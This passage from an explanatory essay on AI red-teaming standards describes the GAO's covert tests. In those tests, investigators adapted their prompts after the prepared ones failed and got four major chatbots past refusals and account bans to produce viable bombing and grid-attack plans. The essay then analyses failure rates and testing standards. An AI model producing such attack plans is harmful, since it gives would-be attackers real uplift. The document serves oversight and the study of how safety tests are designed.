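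| New York's RAISE Act | Due in force on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | For those who adopt it | Some, mainly for security |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In preparation | No | None final |
| OWASP manual | Published, voluntary | No | A method, but no pass mark |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft, voluntary | No | Yes, as advice |

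None of these documents specifies how many campaigns would be enough for the fictional assistant, or how low its failure rate should be. That may be unavoidable, because the answer depends on the threat. The developer still has to justify its own figures, even if it complies with the rules.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In most published tests, the companies knew that testing was under way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead tested platforms covertly. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms in April 2026 according to usage statistics. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled them A to D without disclosing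 which was which.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post about the GAO report, describes the test design in more detail. Investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies. When all of these failed, they adapted to each platform's answers. GAO had decided in advance to end a test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

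All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but investigators got past them with common techniques. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

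To check whether the plans were viable, investigators did research, visited sites and interviewed experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). GAO called a plan "viable" if someone could probably carry it out with the information provided, which is weaker than saying that the attack would succeed. Investigators did not build or attack anything and, according to Brinsa, could not verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they found some factual errors about the sites.

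The GAO report includes the companies' replies. Anthropic took the finding seriously and accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports that all four told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

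### What the GAO tests can establish

The design of GAO's red-team study makes it good evidence that the safeguards of all four platforms could fail against a realistic attacker. GAO attacked the products that the public uses, with their filters and account bans in place. It set a stopping rule beforehand, had experts check the answers and needed no company's permission.

GAO's experiment is poor evidence of how often the platforms fail. GAO ran it once on each platform, according to ABC News. After one success in one trial, the true success rate for such campaigns could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. Pooling the four tests gives a lower limit of about 40% for the average rate, but only if the tests were independent, and investigators may have used what they learned on one platform on the next.

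Even if GAO had published the platforms' names, the tests would also not show which platform is safer, because no platform faced both scenarios. One that failed on the bombing might have resisted the attack on the grid, or the reverse. The 12 hours are also not comparable to the six that the British institute needed for GPT-5.5, because the institute was looking for a universal jailbreak and GAO needed a single plan.

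The time limit is also weak evidence about novices, because GAO's investigators may have been more skilled than the people they pretended to be. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. On the report's web page, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. That would be considerable uplift, but GAO does not seem to have measured it by giving similar people the same task without AI, so the comparison is a judgment by investigators and experts.

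OpenAI's reply shows why a report has to state what it counts as one trial. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. GAO counted whole conversations, and its one test of ChatGPT succeeded. Both figures can be correct, but a novice who wants a plan cares whether the whole conversation produces one. OpenAI's figure also comes from the company's own judge, and outsiders cannot repeat the scoring because GAO redacted the details.

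GAO had good reason to redact them, and it shared its findings with the companies on request. But the public learned of the results on November 18, about seven months after the tests, when the companies could say that their products had changed. GAO could check whether the results still hold by repeating the tests on current versions, with both scenarios on every platform and several investigators working separately. Running each scenario three times on each platform would take 24 campaigns, or at most 576 working hours under the same stopping rule. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January 2027 and could then ask the companies which fixes they have retested.

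### Common standards and box-ticking

Kaur argues for common standards by analogy with medicine. Regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, they began to require pre-registered trials large enough to detect the harms in question. Applying the same rules to every company also makes it harder to choose a flattering measure. If OpenAI and GAO had agreed on the unit of trial beforehand, they would have avoided one of their disagreements.

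The opposing worry is that companies will do only what earns credit on the checklist. A developer could go through all eight of OWASP's phases in an afternoon, or hire an outside evaluator for a single day and count that as independent testing. Fixed lists of attacks are worse, because engineers can train the safeguards to recognize every attack listed.

GAO's tests support this worry. If Brinsa's account is right, all four platforms would have passed a checklist of the prepared prompts. Each then failed within hours against investigators who could change their approach. A regulator who required only that checklist would have certified products that investigators could still misuse.

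This is a strong argument against standardizing the attacks but a weak one against standardizing the reports, because testers can still try any attack if they have to report exact counts, the unit of trial and the active safeguards. A developer can still fill in such a form after a weak test, but readers can then see more easily that the test was weak. A report of one eight-hour campaign with no positive control would be complete, but no competent reader would accept it as grounds for release.

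A sensible standard would set the definitions and the reporting fields but let testers choose their attacks. It could also reserve a set share of testing hours, perhaps half, for unscripted attempts by people who did not build the safeguards. Someone outside the company would still need the authority to reject a test that could not have found the failures that matter, even if every reporting field was filled in.
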